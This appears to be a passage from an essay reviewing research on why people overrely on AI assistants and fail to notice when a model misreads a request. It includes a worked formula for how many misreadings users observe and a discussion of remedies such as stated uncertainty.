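Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research showing that conversation in ordinary language makes people more likely to see a system as humanlike. This could lead people to assume that a model with a given skill also has the more basic skills a person would need for it. For example, a person who discusses a photograph fluently can almost certainly see what is in it, but a model may produce the same fluent description without having received the photograph.

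The experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much understanding people attribute to an assistant. People felt better understood by the assistant that asked clarifying questions, and they then checked its answers less. The feeling was partly justified, because the assistant had learned more about what they wanted. But a relevant question shows only that the assistant has identified something important, and people seem to have taken it as evidence that the assistant would use their reply correctly.

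### Accepting an output that one could have checked

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as Omnilert's reviewer may have done with the Doritos alert. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a doctor signs a note without noticing that an AI scribe left out a patient's depression.

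The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A company can make corrections easier by redesigning a screen, but this won't help users who never suspect that anything is wrong.

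People may hand a task to AI with very little thought. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to work out what day it will be in two days if today is Monday, but more than 21 per cent did so. To find another word for "enjoy", 54 per cent used it. The AI presumably got both right, so this isn't overreliance in itself. But someone who hands over a question they could answer in a second is unlikely to check the AI's answer by working it out themselves.

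*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Effects that large probably depend on how often the advice was wrong. If most of the advice in an experiment is bad, people who follow it will do very badly, but following advice might work well with a tool that is nearly always right.

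### Why misreadings go unnoticed

Researchers often study overreliance by planting false statements in a chatbot's answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants worked on tasks with a chatbot and a search engine side by side, and the researchers measured how much of the planted misinformation influenced the final work. A search can expose false statements but often not misreadings, because a chatbot that misreads a request can still give a true answer.

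For example, a traveller asks which of two trains arrives first, and the assistant says that the 9.15 is earlier than the 9.40. The assistant has compared departure times, which match the timetable, but the 9.40 is an express that arrives 20 minutes before the 9.15. The answer looks normal unless the traveller rereads the question. Misreadings of pictures and documents can go unnoticed in the same way.

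This can make people overestimate a model even if they reason without any bias. Let e be the share of requests that the model misreads, c the share of answers that the user compares with the input, and d the chance of spotting a misreading during a comparison. The share of all requests in which the user notices a misreading is then

observed rate = e × c × d

In an invented example, a model misreads 10 per cent of requests, and a user checks one answer in five and spots four in five of the misreadings among those. The user therefore observes a misreading rate of 1.6 per cent. After 100 requests, the user will have noticed one or two of the ten misreadings, and may sincerely report that the model nearly always understands. People who don't check every answer will underestimate the rate unless they allow for the errors they missed.

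Trust can then reinforce itself. A user who sees few errors has less reason to check, which lowers c, and so sees even fewer. This cycle stops when a misreading has an obvious consequence, such as a missed train. That may be why people joke about absurd answers, such as advice to walk to the car wash, but say little about misread documents, which are harder to notice and may do more harm.

### What reduces overreliance

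Stated uncertainty has the clearest effect on people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose strongly with each step. When the phrase matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though generally still not as good as the models' own probabilities. The team found this by selecting, from estimates it had already collected, those in which the phrase happened to match. It did not test an assistant that fits its wording to its confidence.

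That remedy depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. On the altered pictures used by Vo and colleagues, two models rated their own confidence very highly although most of their answers were wrong. An assistant whose wording matched such ratings would say "I am sure" about most of its misreadings, and users would trust it more. Probabilities read from inside a model might be a better guide than these self-reported ratings. But they can also be high when the model has misread a question, because its answer can be correct for the question as misread.

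General warnings look less promising. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants missed some errors in a model's answers even though they had relevant backgrounds and knew the purpose of the experiment. Knowing that researchers are interested in errors is a stronger warning than small print under a chat window. Participants might still have missed more errors without that knowledge.

Showing people errors reduces their reliance, but by very different amounts. In the diagram experiment, five times as many mistakes lowered the average bid by only about a fifth. In the forecasting studies, people became so wary that they bet on worse forecasts. A good intervention would reduce reliance only on wrong answers, but a list of past mistakes doesn't show which future answers will be wrong. Making people more willing to use a tool has the same problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found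 in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This helps if the algorithm forecasts better than they do, but being able to edit an assistant's answers could also make people comfortable with one that has misread them.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research on two more specific remedies. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Ranking these remedies by their published effects would be a mistake because the experiments measure different things. Among the studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), some counted the errors people accepted, one recorded which car people chose, and one asked participants how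 much they had relied on the system.

Both remedies could be adapted to misreadings, though none of these experiments tried it. Before reading a reply, a user could note what it has to contain, such as an arrival time or a restaurant under £30. An assistant that counts rings could put a numbered dot on each ring, and an assistant that summarises a letter could show the date it reports beside the sentence that mentions the appointment. The user could then compare the answer with the input in a few seconds.
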